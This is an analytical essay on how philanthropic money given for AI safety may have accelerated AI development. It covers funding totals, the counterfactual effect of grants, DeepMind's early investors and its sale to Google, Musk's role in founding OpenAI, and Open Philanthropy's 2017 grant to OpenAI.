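# AI safety funding that may have sped up AI, and how funders screen for harm

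## How money given for safety can speed up AI

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, whether through misuse or loss of human control. The field includes technical research on how AI systems behave, work on laws and standards, and training people for both. Private donors have paid for much of this work, and some of their money went to what are now frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models. In 2017 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave money to OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. In 2021 investors who worried about the dangers of AI helped start Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. Donors also paid for tests, research and training that such companies use.

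Critics say these payments worsened the problem the donors wanted to reduce. They argue that the money improved AI's capabilities (what the systems can do, as distinct from how safely they do it) sooner than would otherwise have happened, and that faster progress is more dangerous. Both claims are disputed, and some of the doubt comes from safety-motivated funders, the donors and investors whose stated aim is to reduce the risks of advanced AI.

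### Who pays, and how much

Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours. In 2025 a single funder, Coefficient Giving, gave over $400 million, and it plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures.

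The total for 2025 depends on what counts as AI safety funding. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, counting technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which means training people and setting up organisations. Coefficient committed $352 million under the same headings in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform that passes donations to AI safety projects, gives $409 million for 2025, based on the public lists of two Coefficient funds. The bulletin's figures for the seven largest funders, as of 1 November 2026, are below. Many are best guesses, and some money appears in more than one row because funders also give through each other.

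| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of money or type of body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Adviser to wealthy donors, with funds of its own |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Swiss nonprofit that also invests in companies |
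| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Pool of more than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Several donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz among them |

80,000 Hours guesses that philanthropists had spent less than $5 billion on AI safety by mid-2026, and cites an estimate that Coefficient supplied well over half of such spending through 2024. A few people's judgement therefore shapes most of the field. The next large source of money may be the AI companies' own shares. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports an estimate that Anthropic's and OpenAI's stock-market listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, for causes of every kind.

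These sums are large for a charitable field but small for the AI industry. Coefficient's leaders Berger and Oehlsen point out in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that spending on AI data centres passed $200 billion in 2024. Coefficient's $168 million for that year was less than 0.1% of that. Safety money is therefore unlikely to speed up AI today through volume alone. It was more likely to do so when the companies were small, and it may still speed up AI where it pays for something scarcer than cash.

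### Grants and investments

A grant is money given for a specific purpose. The funder may attach conditions but gets no ownership or financial return. An investment buys part of a company, so the funder gains if the company grows and may also get a vote on how it is run.

*Impact investing*, a short reference entry, says that an investment made to do good helps only if the company ends up with more capital than it would otherwise have received. That is hard to achieve unless the investor accepts a below-market return or buys into a private company that other investors cannot or will not back. The same test applies to harm. If a bank would gladly have invested instead, the investor's cash has neither helped the company nor sped it up.

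A funder that owns shares in AI companies also profits from growth that it may want governments to restrain. Coefficient now invests in some for-profit AI safety and biosecurity companies, and by default it immediately gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes mosquito nets. The foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures should keep a financial interest in the companies it funds. The rule addresses the conflict of interest, but it doesn't govern how the companies use the capital.

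### Whether faster is worse

The main argument against speeding up AI is that researchers need years to learn how to control powerful systems, and governments need years to write rules for them. If the systems arrive sooner, less of that work will be finished.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, adds that AI progress is exponential, so a small push now has large effects later. It also warns that if every safety researcher excused a small push, the pushes would add up. How much sooner a push brings later advances depends on whether it raises capabilities once or permanently raises their growth rate. Suppose that capabilities, on some scale, double every year. If a project raises them once by 10 per cent, every later level arrives about seven weeks early, whether it was two years away or twenty. If a project instead raises the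 growth rate by 5 per cent, a level that was ten years away arrives nearly six months early, and one that was twenty years away arrives nearly a year early. Outsiders can rarely tell which kind of push a grant gave.

Some people who worry just as much about AI doubt that speeding it up is bad. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists several of their reasons. Faster progress now may mean fewer sudden jumps later, which may matter more than the number of years available. It may also use up easy gains and slow later progress. Safety work may be of little use until researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones, in which case early years are worth less than late ones.

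The first two of these reasons rest on the idea of an "overhang", a stock of unused potential that developers could quickly turn into capabilities if they chose to and were free to. The worry is that holding AI back builds up this potential, which developers then use all at once. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* looks at limits on the computing power that developers may use to train models. It finds that such limits lead to a later rush only if they end or fail suddenly and progress can then catch up most of the way to where it would have been. If either condition isn't met, the limits produce a real delay.

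Another objection is that delaying AI leaves humanity exposed to other dangers for longer, since a superintelligent system, one far more able than any human, could perhaps protect us from engineered diseases and other catastrophes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of the others, and tends to raise it if not. To use invented numbers, if another year of preparation lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by half a percentage point, and another year of exposure to everything else adds a tenth of a point, waiting lowers the total risk. Most safety-motivated funders rank AI among the greatest dangers, which is why they tend to favor waiting.

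Berger and Oehlsen think it very important that democracies keep their lead in AI over authoritarian countries, which is hard to reconcile with wanting everyone to slow down. So the largest funder in the field may not regard every gain in capabilities as a loss.

In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's grantmaking on AI governance, wrote that he did not know whether speeding up AI across the board would be good or bad. It might improve the odds of a good outcome, for instance because faster economic growth makes politics less of a zero-sum fight. It might also make catastrophe more likely by leaving researchers and governments less time to develop, test and use safeguards. He had the same doubt about tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce the danger or might give the lead to countries with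 lower safety standards. Muehlhauser called this "sign uncertainty", meaning that the funder does not know whether achieving a grant's goal would be good or bad. It lowers the grant's expected value, often so much that Open Philanthropy chose other goals. He added that he met the problem more often in governance than in grants to technical researchers, though those could have it too.

One response is to judge projects by differential progress, which means speeding up safety relative to capabilities, even if AI progress as a whole gets faster. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* recommends a version of this for technology in general. A project that advances safety by a year and capabilities by a week looks worth funding by this standard, even to someone who fears faster AI progress. However, safety and capabilities have no common unit, so the comparison usually depends on someone's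 judgement.

### Five routes from safety money to faster AI

The simplest case is money given to an AI developer. A laboratory that receives a grant for safety research can hire more people and buy more computing power. If the grant covers work that the laboratory would have paid for anyway, it can spend the money it saves on capabilities.

An organisation also benefits from a respected funder's name, apart from the money. Through this endorsement effect, an engineer who would turn down an ordinary AI start-up might join one backed by a foundation known for its caution.

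Safety funding can also create a new competitor. When a safety-minded start-up builds a model as good as the market leader's, the leader may release its next model earlier than planned, even if the start-up was willing to wait.

Developers also use the results of safety research. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. The method interested safety researchers as a way to make AI do what people want, and it also made chatbots better products. Capability spillover, which much of the literature calls a "capabilities externality", is the part of a safety project's results that helps make AI more capable. Funders do not deny that safety work can have this effect. Berger and Oehlsen write that better safety can accelerate progress, because it makes a technology more useful, earns it public acceptance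 and prevents disasters that would halt it. They count this as a benefit, but a critic could agree that safety speeds up progress in these ways and count it as a harm.

The last way safety funding can speed up AI is by training people who then join AI developers. A graduate of a safety course may start on a frontier AI company's safety team and later use the same skills to make its models more capable. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, more than 80 per cent of the alumni of MATS, a training programme that Coefficient funds, work full-time in AI safety and security, and they make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies. These figures do not show how much of the alumni's work at those companies also improves capabilities.

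### What the money changed

None of these routes matters if the same thing would have happened without the funder. The effect of a grant or investment is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the money. Displacement occurs when one funder's money replaces money that would have come from someone else.

Suppose a foundation gives an AI laboratory $10 million. Without the grant, the laboratory would have raised $8 million of that from other people, who now keep their money, so the grant has displaced $8 million and added $2 million. The endorsement effect can raise or lower that net gain. If the foundation's name persuades other donors to give a further $6 million, the same grant leaves the laboratory $8 million better off than it would have been without the foundation. If the name instead puts off an investor who had $3 million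 ready, because the investor expects a cautious laboratory to earn less, the same grant leaves the laboratory $1 million worse off.

The effect on AI also depends on how the other donors spend the displaced $8 million. AI is hardly affected if they spend it on malaria nets, but if they give it to a rival laboratory, the foundation has indirectly sped up AI through a grant that doesn't appear in its own accounts.

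80,000 Hours argues that grants usually do change things, because philanthropy is not an efficient market. Good projects go unnoticed, and founders may have taken other jobs by the time money arrives. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, describes seed funding for two researchers who were leaving a major AI laboratory to start a new organisation. Both had other offers, and Brewer thinks a slower decision would probably have lost them. This is a good argument, but a funder who claims that its money was decisive for the successes cannot simply assume that it was replaceable in the cases that went wrong. There can be a legitimate reason for the difference, since a small charity may have three possible donors while a promising AI company may have dozens of interested venture capitalists, but the funder has to show which situation it was in.

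### Why the sign is hard to establish afterwards

These questions are still mostly unsettled, because nobody can rerun the years since 2017 without a particular grant and compare the results. A medical trial uses a control group to make that comparison, but there was only one OpenAI and one Anthropic, and each had many causes besides its early funders.

The effects are also slow and may change direction. A grant can speed up a company in its second year, improve its safety practices in its fifth and give it a dangerous lead in its tenth, so whether the grant looks helpful or harmful depends on when someone evaluates it. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 essay, Muehlhauser singled out some governance work as probably helpful, but wrote that the benefit was presumably very small in each case and that some uncertainty typically remained about whether the work helped or harmed.

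Finally, the public record often relies on information from the funder. The 80,000 Hours guide discloses that Coefficient is the charity's main funder and the author's former employer, and that Coefficient supplied the previously unpublished figure of over $400 million for 2025. The public lists give a similar total, but they also come from Coefficient, are incomplete, and change after the fact. Manifund found that they omitted a $160 million grant, Coefficient's largest ever for AI safety, and that the 2025 total for one fund had dropped by $12 million within two weeks. It is even harder for outsiders to check who else would have paid for the work, because the funder and the recipient are best placed to know and both have a reputation at stake.

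Some grantmakers have privately told 80,000 Hours that they regretted grants that had done harm. Its guide gives as examples advocacy that provoked a political backlash and poor research that discredited a promising approach. It names no grants, and neither example is about speeding up AI.

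## The early backers of DeepMind and the founding of OpenAI

DeepMind is the earliest major case in which people who feared advanced AI helped fund its development. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the company in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can match human thinking in general. Google bought it in 2014 for a reported $650 million, according to eNCA's *Google-parent Alphabet shakes up AI division* (2026), and DeepMind now develops Google's Gemini models.

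### An introduction and a first cheque

DeepMind found its first investor, Peter Thiel, through Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was among the first to warn that AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky hosted a yearly AI conference with Thiel's money, according to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people. In August 2010 Hassabis gave a talk in San Francisco on ways to build AGI, which Hodson describes in *DeepMind and Google*. Legg already knew Yudkowsky's circle and introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the conference. Yudkowsky then introduced both founders to Thiel, according to Millicosm's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind.

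Hassabis had prepared for a year. He knew Thiel loved chess, so at a party at Thiel's house he talked about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight. Thiel agreed to see the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, Business Insider reports, citing The New York Times.

Almost every other investor turned DeepMind down. Tremendous (2026), an angel investor's blog, calls the refusals reasonable because DeepMind had no product and no revenue. Hassabis recalled that finding the first money was "very hard". Yudkowsky's introduction cost nothing and appears in no list of grants, but it may have helped DeepMind more than all the money later invested by people worried about AI.

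### Who was worried and who was not

Thiel paid for Yudkowsky's conference, but he does not seem to have invested in DeepMind because he was worried about AI. LessWrong's *Book review* of Mallaby's history reports that he was comfortable backing DeepMind partly because so few others would. By late 2012 he had stopped investing in it, on the grounds that it had become too expensive and too mainstream. A funder motivated by safety would be unlikely to stop because the company was too mainstream.

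Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, is the clearest case of an investor who acted out of concern. Tallinn was a sceptic until a four-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in March 2009, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, says instead that investing in DeepMind awakened Tallinn's fears. Semafor's version is more likely, because it gives a date and a place, and the date is before DeepMind existed.

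Later accounts have often exaggerated Tallinn's part. When someone wrote online that Tallinn and Thiel had funded DeepMind, Tallinn replied that his investment fund had skipped the first funding round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. At the reported sale price, that stake would have been worth about $6.5 million.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, also bought a small stake, but his motive is harder to classify. Kahn writes that Musk, too, first became afraid of superhuman AI through investing in DeepMind. If so, that fear cannot explain his first purchase, but it may explain why he tried to buy the whole company in early 2014, "allegedly to safeguard it for humanity", as Mallaby puts it.

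DeepMind's first funding came from an investor who liked making unpopular investments. Investors motivated by fear of AI came later and bought only a small share of the company.

### Tallinn's displacement argument

Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that he had wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", but by then he thought the strategy had failed. The argument for it is that a worried investor's money only replaces someone else's, so the investment does no harm. It also gains some influence over a dangerous project, because a worried shareholder may use a vote or a conversation with the founders in ways that an indifferent one would not.

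Tallinn's investment could have displaced other investors' money only if others were waiting to invest, and DeepMind rarely had investors waiting. None were waiting in 2010. Later, as salaries in the field rose, Hassabis was spending half his time looking for money in California and hated it, according to the Millicosm review. Thiel had dropped out, and these fundraising difficulties were a main reason for selling the company. Tallinn's money therefore probably increased what DeepMind had to spend, though the increase may have been smaller than his investment, because founders who cannot fill a whole round can often still find a buyer for 1 per cent, perhaps at a slightly lower price.

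Google, Facebook and Musk did compete to buy DeepMind when it was up for sale, and anyone who outbid Google then would have displaced its money in Tallinn's sense. But the worried investors could not easily pay that much. The LessWrong reviewer doubts that Musk could have raised enough without Thiel, but adds that OpenAI and Anthropic later showed an independent company could do it with difficulty. Displacement was thus least plausible in the rounds that Tallinn could afford. A difficulty for critics of the early funding is that much more money from worried investors might have sped DeepMind up but might also have kept it independent of Google.

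Any investors' money that Tallinn's investment displaced was unlikely to go to a rival laboratory, because few companies were openly trying to build AGI in 2012. The argument was therefore stronger in this respect for DeepMind than it would be for an AI company today.

Semafor describes Tallinn as a DeepMind board member, which would have let him put his views to the founders and learn their plans. However, a holder of 1 per cent cannot block a sale, and both reviews of Mallaby's book describe Hassabis, not the investors, as leading the negotiations with Google. Tallinn lost his shareholder vote once Google owned the shares.

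Musk's stake was also small but had a larger effect, one that an investor worried about AI should not want. Musk bragged about the stake to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, which drew Google's attention to DeepMind. The Millicosm reviewer treats this as the start of the bidding war. The LessWrong reviewer more cautiously calls Musk's role "possibly important".

Thiel first backed DeepMind when nearly everyone else had refused, so he displaced no other investor, and his money may have decided whether the company existed at all. A first investment also makes the next round easier, because later investors can judge a working team instead of an idea. An early backer who fears the technology therefore can't claim that the money made no difference, and has to argue that this team was better than whoever would have come along later. There was some reason to believe this about DeepMind. Legg came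 from the same circle as Yudkowsky, and Hassabis hoped to gather the best researchers into a single careful project, sometimes likened to the Manhattan Project, so that nobody would need to race.

It is uncertain how much Thiel's first cheque sped up AI. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory in Toronto built AlexNet, an image-recognition program that set off a rush to hire AI researchers, and DeepMind's backers had no part in it. Neural networks would have taken off anyway, but without Thiel the first well-funded laboratory with AGI as its declared aim might have come later.

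### What became of the terms of the sale

Facebook offered more for DeepMind than Google did, but Hassabis turned it down after a talk with Mark Zuckerberg. He concluded that Zuckerberg did not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. The LessWrong reviewer writes that Google won mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. Hassabis did not fully trust Google either, and bargained for safeguards as well as money. According to TIME, DeepMind's leaders got Google to promise that their technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. An independent ethics board was reportedly another condition.

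The board met once, informally, at SpaceX in 2015, and then lapsed. Hassabis had invited Musk to join it, partly to prevent hard feelings over the failed bid, and the investor Reid Hoffman also attended. Musk and Hoffman both backed OpenAI later that year. According to Mallaby, Hassabis was angry that they had listened to DeepMind's plans in his presence and then used them to "double-cross him".

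DeepMind's leaders kept negotiating with Google for more independence until their bid failed in 2021. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other AI team, Google Brain. Hassabis has since said that he decided to use the energy devoted to "the trustless negotiation" to build trust with Google instead. "Safety isn't about governance structures," he said. That was a reasonable response to years of failed talks, but it left the 2014 promise dependent on the goodwill of Google's management.

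For a while the limit on military work looked firm, though more because of Google's employees than because of the sale agreement. In 2018 staff protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse (Fortune, 2026) and published principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance. Hassabis and DeepMind also signed a public pledge that year not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

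The Next Web lists the steps by which Google then returned to military work. Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022. In February 2025 it deleted the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles, citing global competition, and Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change. The Pentagon launched a service built on Gemini in December 2025, and Google extended access to classified networks in April 2026.

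Google's April contract with the Pentagon allows "any lawful government purpose". It rules out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but gives Google no power to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google said it was proud to support national security alongside other leading laboratories, in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

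About 600 employees signed a letter against the deal but failed to stop it. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, campaigned against it for months and then resigned. In an essay for Transformer, Turner calls DeepMind "an experiment in responsible corporate governance" that had finally failed. Hassabis maintains that DeepMind's principles have not changed. His claim is hard to reconcile with the 2014 promise as TIME reports it. However, the sale agreement's wording is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google broke a binding term or only an informal understanding.

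In August 2026 Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind to become its chair and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports directly to Google's chief executive and has no separate title as head of DeepMind (Nolan, 2026).

The early backers could do nothing about this because they had lost their influence when they sold their shares in 2014, just as the safeguards were supposed to begin. It isn't clear that an independent DeepMind would have refused the Pentagon, since OpenAI, which Google has never owned, signed an agreement with it. Of the leading AI companies, only Anthropic refused, according to another report in Fortune (2026), and the Pentagon responded by ordering the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products.

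### Musk's money and OpenAI

Mallaby writes that a year after the loss of DeepMind, Musk was still bitter and was calling Hassabis an evil genius because Hassabis had once worked on a computer game of that name. In 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory, which Kahn describes as a kind of counterweight to Google and DeepMind.

Musk testified in the spring of 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had once asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity, and that Page had said this would be fine as long as AI survived. Conversations like that helped persuade Musk to start OpenAI, according to Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026). He was recalling events from a decade earlier, in a case where he stood to gain from looking selfless. But Mallaby also writes in his history that Page called it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing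 people, so the quarrel was probably real. Rivalry may also have motivated Musk. Mallaby says that if Musk could not be the one to build AI, "he wanted nobody to do so", which fits the failed bid but not the decision to found another laboratory.

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). These were donations, so he received no shares. Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI a similar amount, $30 million, in 2017. Musk thought sums of this size were far too small to compete. "Even raising several hundred million won't be enough," he wrote in a 2018 email from the trial evidence, quoted by the radio station AM 870 The Answer.

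Musk sued in 2024, four years after his last contribution. According to Local News Matters, he claimed that his donations had created a charitable trust, that OpenAI's leaders had breached it by turning to commerce, and that they and Microsoft should give up $134 billion in gains. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury Musk was trying to attach conditions to the gifts years after making them. OpenAI also argued throughout that Musk had once supported the kind of for-profit structure he was now challenging.

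On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding at once. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* reports that this ended the case before jurors could consider whether OpenAI had misused the donations or broken promises. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, according to DW. We therefore know from the trial what Musk gave and what he says he wanted, but not whether OpenAI was legally bound to respect it. A modest lesson for other donors is to write down their conditions and act quickly if the recipient breaks them.

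### How far the first backers are responsible

Yudkowsky's introduction can be linked to the founding of OpenAI. It led to Thiel's investment, which kept DeepMind in business. Google then bought DeepMind, and Musk and Altman founded OpenAI as a rival. The Millicosm reviewer dates the real beginning of the AI race to OpenAI's founding. If the reviewer is right, a few conversations among people worried about AI helped start the competition they now fear most.

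But each step in that chain might have happened some other way, which weakens the charge against the people at the start of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI was certain to appear once DeepMind existed, that DeepMind had an even chance of finding another first backer without Thiel, and that without DeepMind there was still an even chance of somebody founding a laboratory to counter Google. Thiel's investment would then have raised the chance of a laboratory like OpenAI from 75 to 100 per cent. If DeepMind had a one-in-fifty chance of collapsing without Tallinn's 1 per cent, his money would have raised that chance by only one percentage point.

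Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable, in which case all these figures would be close to zero. The LessWrong reviewer isn't convinced. People usually call the race inevitable because of rivalry between the United States and China, but the reviewer argues that nuclear treaties have held between countries more hostile than those two are now. The reviewer also finds that much of Mallaby's own evidence suggests Altman and Musk started the race for reasons unrelated to China. I find this reading of 2015 more convincing, although Google and Facebook were already competing for AI researchers, and some commercial race was likely with or without OpenAI.

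It also matters what the backers could have foreseen. A careful investor in 2010 could have predicted that a laboratory making visible progress towards AGI would attract rich buyers and then imitators, because successful start-ups usually do, even though nobody could have predicted a quarrel between Musk and Page at a party. Hassabis's hope for a single careful project depended on the imitators staying away, and neither Thiel nor Tallinn could keep them away.

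Musk is much more directly responsible, because he was involved at nearly every stage. He invested in DeepMind, boasted about it to Page, tried to buy it, sat in on its only ethics board meeting, and then helped found and fund its main competitor. If he acted out of fear of AI, as he says, he is the clearest example of an early DeepMind investor whose efforts backfired, and most of the harm came from what he did after he invested.

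## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit little more than a year old, Open Philanthropy promised it $30 million over three years, or $10 million a year. 80,000 Hours put total donations to AI safety in 2017 at about $9 million. That is less than one year's payment to OpenAI, so the figure must exclude this grant.

Open Philanthropy's public summary of the decision, *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), gives the terms. The money was a gift and brought no shares, but Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy thought that funding OpenAI's general work would probably do some good by itself, but it wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". By Open Philanthropy's own standard,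 then, the money paid for the board seat, and the grant's success would depend on that seat.

### The case for the partnership

OpenAI first asked for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the larger arrangement, which included general support OpenAI could spend on anything. It knew this would mostly fund capabilities work, as it wrote that most of OpenAI's current work was on advancing the state of the art. A grant restricted to safety would have been easier to defend, though it could also have freed OpenAI's own money for capabilities.

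Open Philanthropy wanted a close relationship with a company that led the field, employed its best researchers and was openly trying to build transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did). It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. Such companies could employ safety researchers, make their concerns respectable, and help shape policy if transformative AI seemed near.

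Karnofsky explained the choice more bluntly at a public event in June 2017, according to a transcript from GiveWell (2017), the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy had just separated. He said foundations knew how to build a field in universities, but the best jobs and most of the prestige in AI were in industry, and "we can't make a grant to Google Brain". OpenAI could accept a grant because it was a nonprofit. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for more work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) and on future policy problems.

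Open Philanthropy expected the size of the grant to surprise people and gave several reasons for the amount. It was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It considered plans for more than ten years ahead unreliable, so it thought a close relationship with a leading laboratory would be more useful than any one line of research. It was also less worried than usual about making a grantee dependent, because OpenAI had other large donors. When one funder supplies most of an organisation's budget, the organisation may answer to nobody else, and outsiders may blame the funder for whatever the organisation does.

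Open Philanthropy's remaining reason for the grant was that, if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would fairly likely be "extraordinarily important", with far more influence than organisations that only worked on reducing risk. That was a good prediction to make more than five years before ChatGPT. But OpenAI's importance also made the grant more dangerous, because a harmful influence on the most important company would do the most damage.

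### Doubts at the time

Open Philanthropy acknowledged one disagreement with OpenAI about strategy. At its launch, OpenAI had stressed that AI should be distributed as widely as possible. Open Philanthropy thought wide distribution might reduce the risks but might also increase them, for example if laboratories needed to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent misuse or accidents. OpenAI had since written that it expected to keep some technologies private for safety reasons, and Open Philanthropy was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements", though it expected some might arise. It saw the different starting assumptions as an advantage because they would make for useful discussion.

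The summary does not discuss whether the $30 million might speed up AI, though Open Philanthropy warned that it could not convey its full thinking. Karnofsky had heard the question by June at the latest, when someone at the GiveWell event asked whether OpenAI might contribute directly to a bad outcome, rather than just fail to bring about a good one.

Karnofsky called the grant "a big risky swing" and said he had concerns. But he thought it misleading to picture AI as a race between safety research and capabilities research. He argued that safety research would become easier as powerful AI came closer, and that ten years of it before any progress in capabilities would be of questionable value. In 2017, he thought, its main value was in building a community of people used to thinking about the problem. If that is right, a modest speed-up does little harm, and the cultural benefit of working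 with a leading laboratory could easily outweigh it. The argument is weaker for the years just before dangerous systems arrive, when by Karnofsky's own reasoning each month of safety research is most valuable. A grant might shorten that final period if it starts a race, but not obviously if it only brings every later advance forward by a few weeks.

Earlier in the same talk, Karnofsky had described "hits-based giving", in which a funder makes ten bets, accepts that nine may have no impact, and hopes the tenth makes up for the rest. He compared it to venture capital. The comparison fits when the worst outcome of a grant is that it achieves nothing, because the funder loses only the money. A grant that backfires can do harm beyond the money lost, so one large failure could outweigh several successes. The person who asked about OpenAI had drawn this distinction, and Karnofsky's answer dealt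 more with how likely harm was than with how hits-based giving should allow for it.

He did say that Open Philanthropy had discussed the pros and cons with those most worried about such harm, including Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. He did not say what they advised. Both organizations received grants from Open Philanthropy, which may have made them less willing to object in public.

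### Housemates and advisers

The summary ends by disclosing that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Dario and Daniela Amodei later left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic.

Open Philanthropy deserves credit for disclosing these ties, and they had some practical value, because a funder that knows a laboratory's researchers well can better judge their intentions. But disclosure did not remove the conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and at least two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. Karnofsky, who would take the board seat, also told the GiveWell audience that he and Cari Tuna gave final approval to grants. Unless they made an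 exception here, he helped approve the largest AI grant when he was about to marry into the family of a senior OpenAI employee.

This means that the usual protection, review by a sceptical person who has no stake in the grant and can refuse it, was weak in the case that most needed it, though it doesn't prove that the decision was wrong. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the summary before publication, so they had a chance to comment on its account of OpenAI's strengths and faults.

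### The review that never appeared

Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews every year and a deeper one after three years, when it would consider renewing the grant. It planned to ask whether the partnership had concretely changed OpenAI's activities or Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still among the leading laboratories, and how far the two organisations still agreed about the risks. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it become one.

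These were good questions, but Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published answers. In 2025, eight years after the award, the grant's web page still did not link to a review. Open Philanthropy had promised to carry out a review but had not promised to publish it, so one may exist in private. OpenAI's nonprofit received only $2.7 million in donations from all sources in 2020 and about $3,000 in 2021, so Open Philanthropy did not renew the grant on a similar scale.

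OpenAI went on to lead the field. But the case for the grant depended on whether it would make concrete differences, and outsiders can't tell whether it did.

### How much the cash mattered

The table uses OpenAI's tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, to estimate what the grant was worth to OpenAI. It assumes that Open Philanthropy paid $10 million in each calendar year.

| Year | OpenAI's spending | Donations received | $10m as share of donations | Months of spending that $10m covered |
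|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $28.7m | $33.2m | 30% | 4.2 |
| 2018 | $51.5m | $49.9m | 20% | 2.3 |
| 2019 | $3.3m (nonprofit only) | $33.6m | 30% | unknown |

The nonprofit's 2019 filing doesn't show the full cost of running OpenAI, because it leaves out the costs of the for-profit arm OpenAI set up that year. If the whole organisation spent at least as much in 2019 as in 2018, the last $10 million of the grant covered at most another 2.3 months, and the full grant paid for at most a little under nine months of work. The grant made up about a quarter of all donations over the three years.

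The payments may have come sooner than this. In *Schedule O*, an attachment to its 2018 filing, OpenAI reported a $20 million pledge that a donor made in 2017 and paid in 2018. Open Philanthropy still owed exactly that amount after its first instalment, but OpenAI did not name the donor and the match may be a coincidence. If the donor was Open Philanthropy, its money still covered just under nine months, but all of it arrived before the for-profit arm existed, when OpenAI could raise money only from donors and lenders.

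OpenAI also had less cash than its reputation as a billion-dollar project suggested. It began 2018 with $6.5 million in the bank, according to Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, which reproduces the filing. That was enough for less than seven weeks of spending at its 2018 rate, and OpenAI owed $3 million to its own officers, directors or key staff. If the first $10 million of the grant had arrived by then, OpenAI would have run out of money before the end of 2017 without it, unless it had spent less or found another donor.

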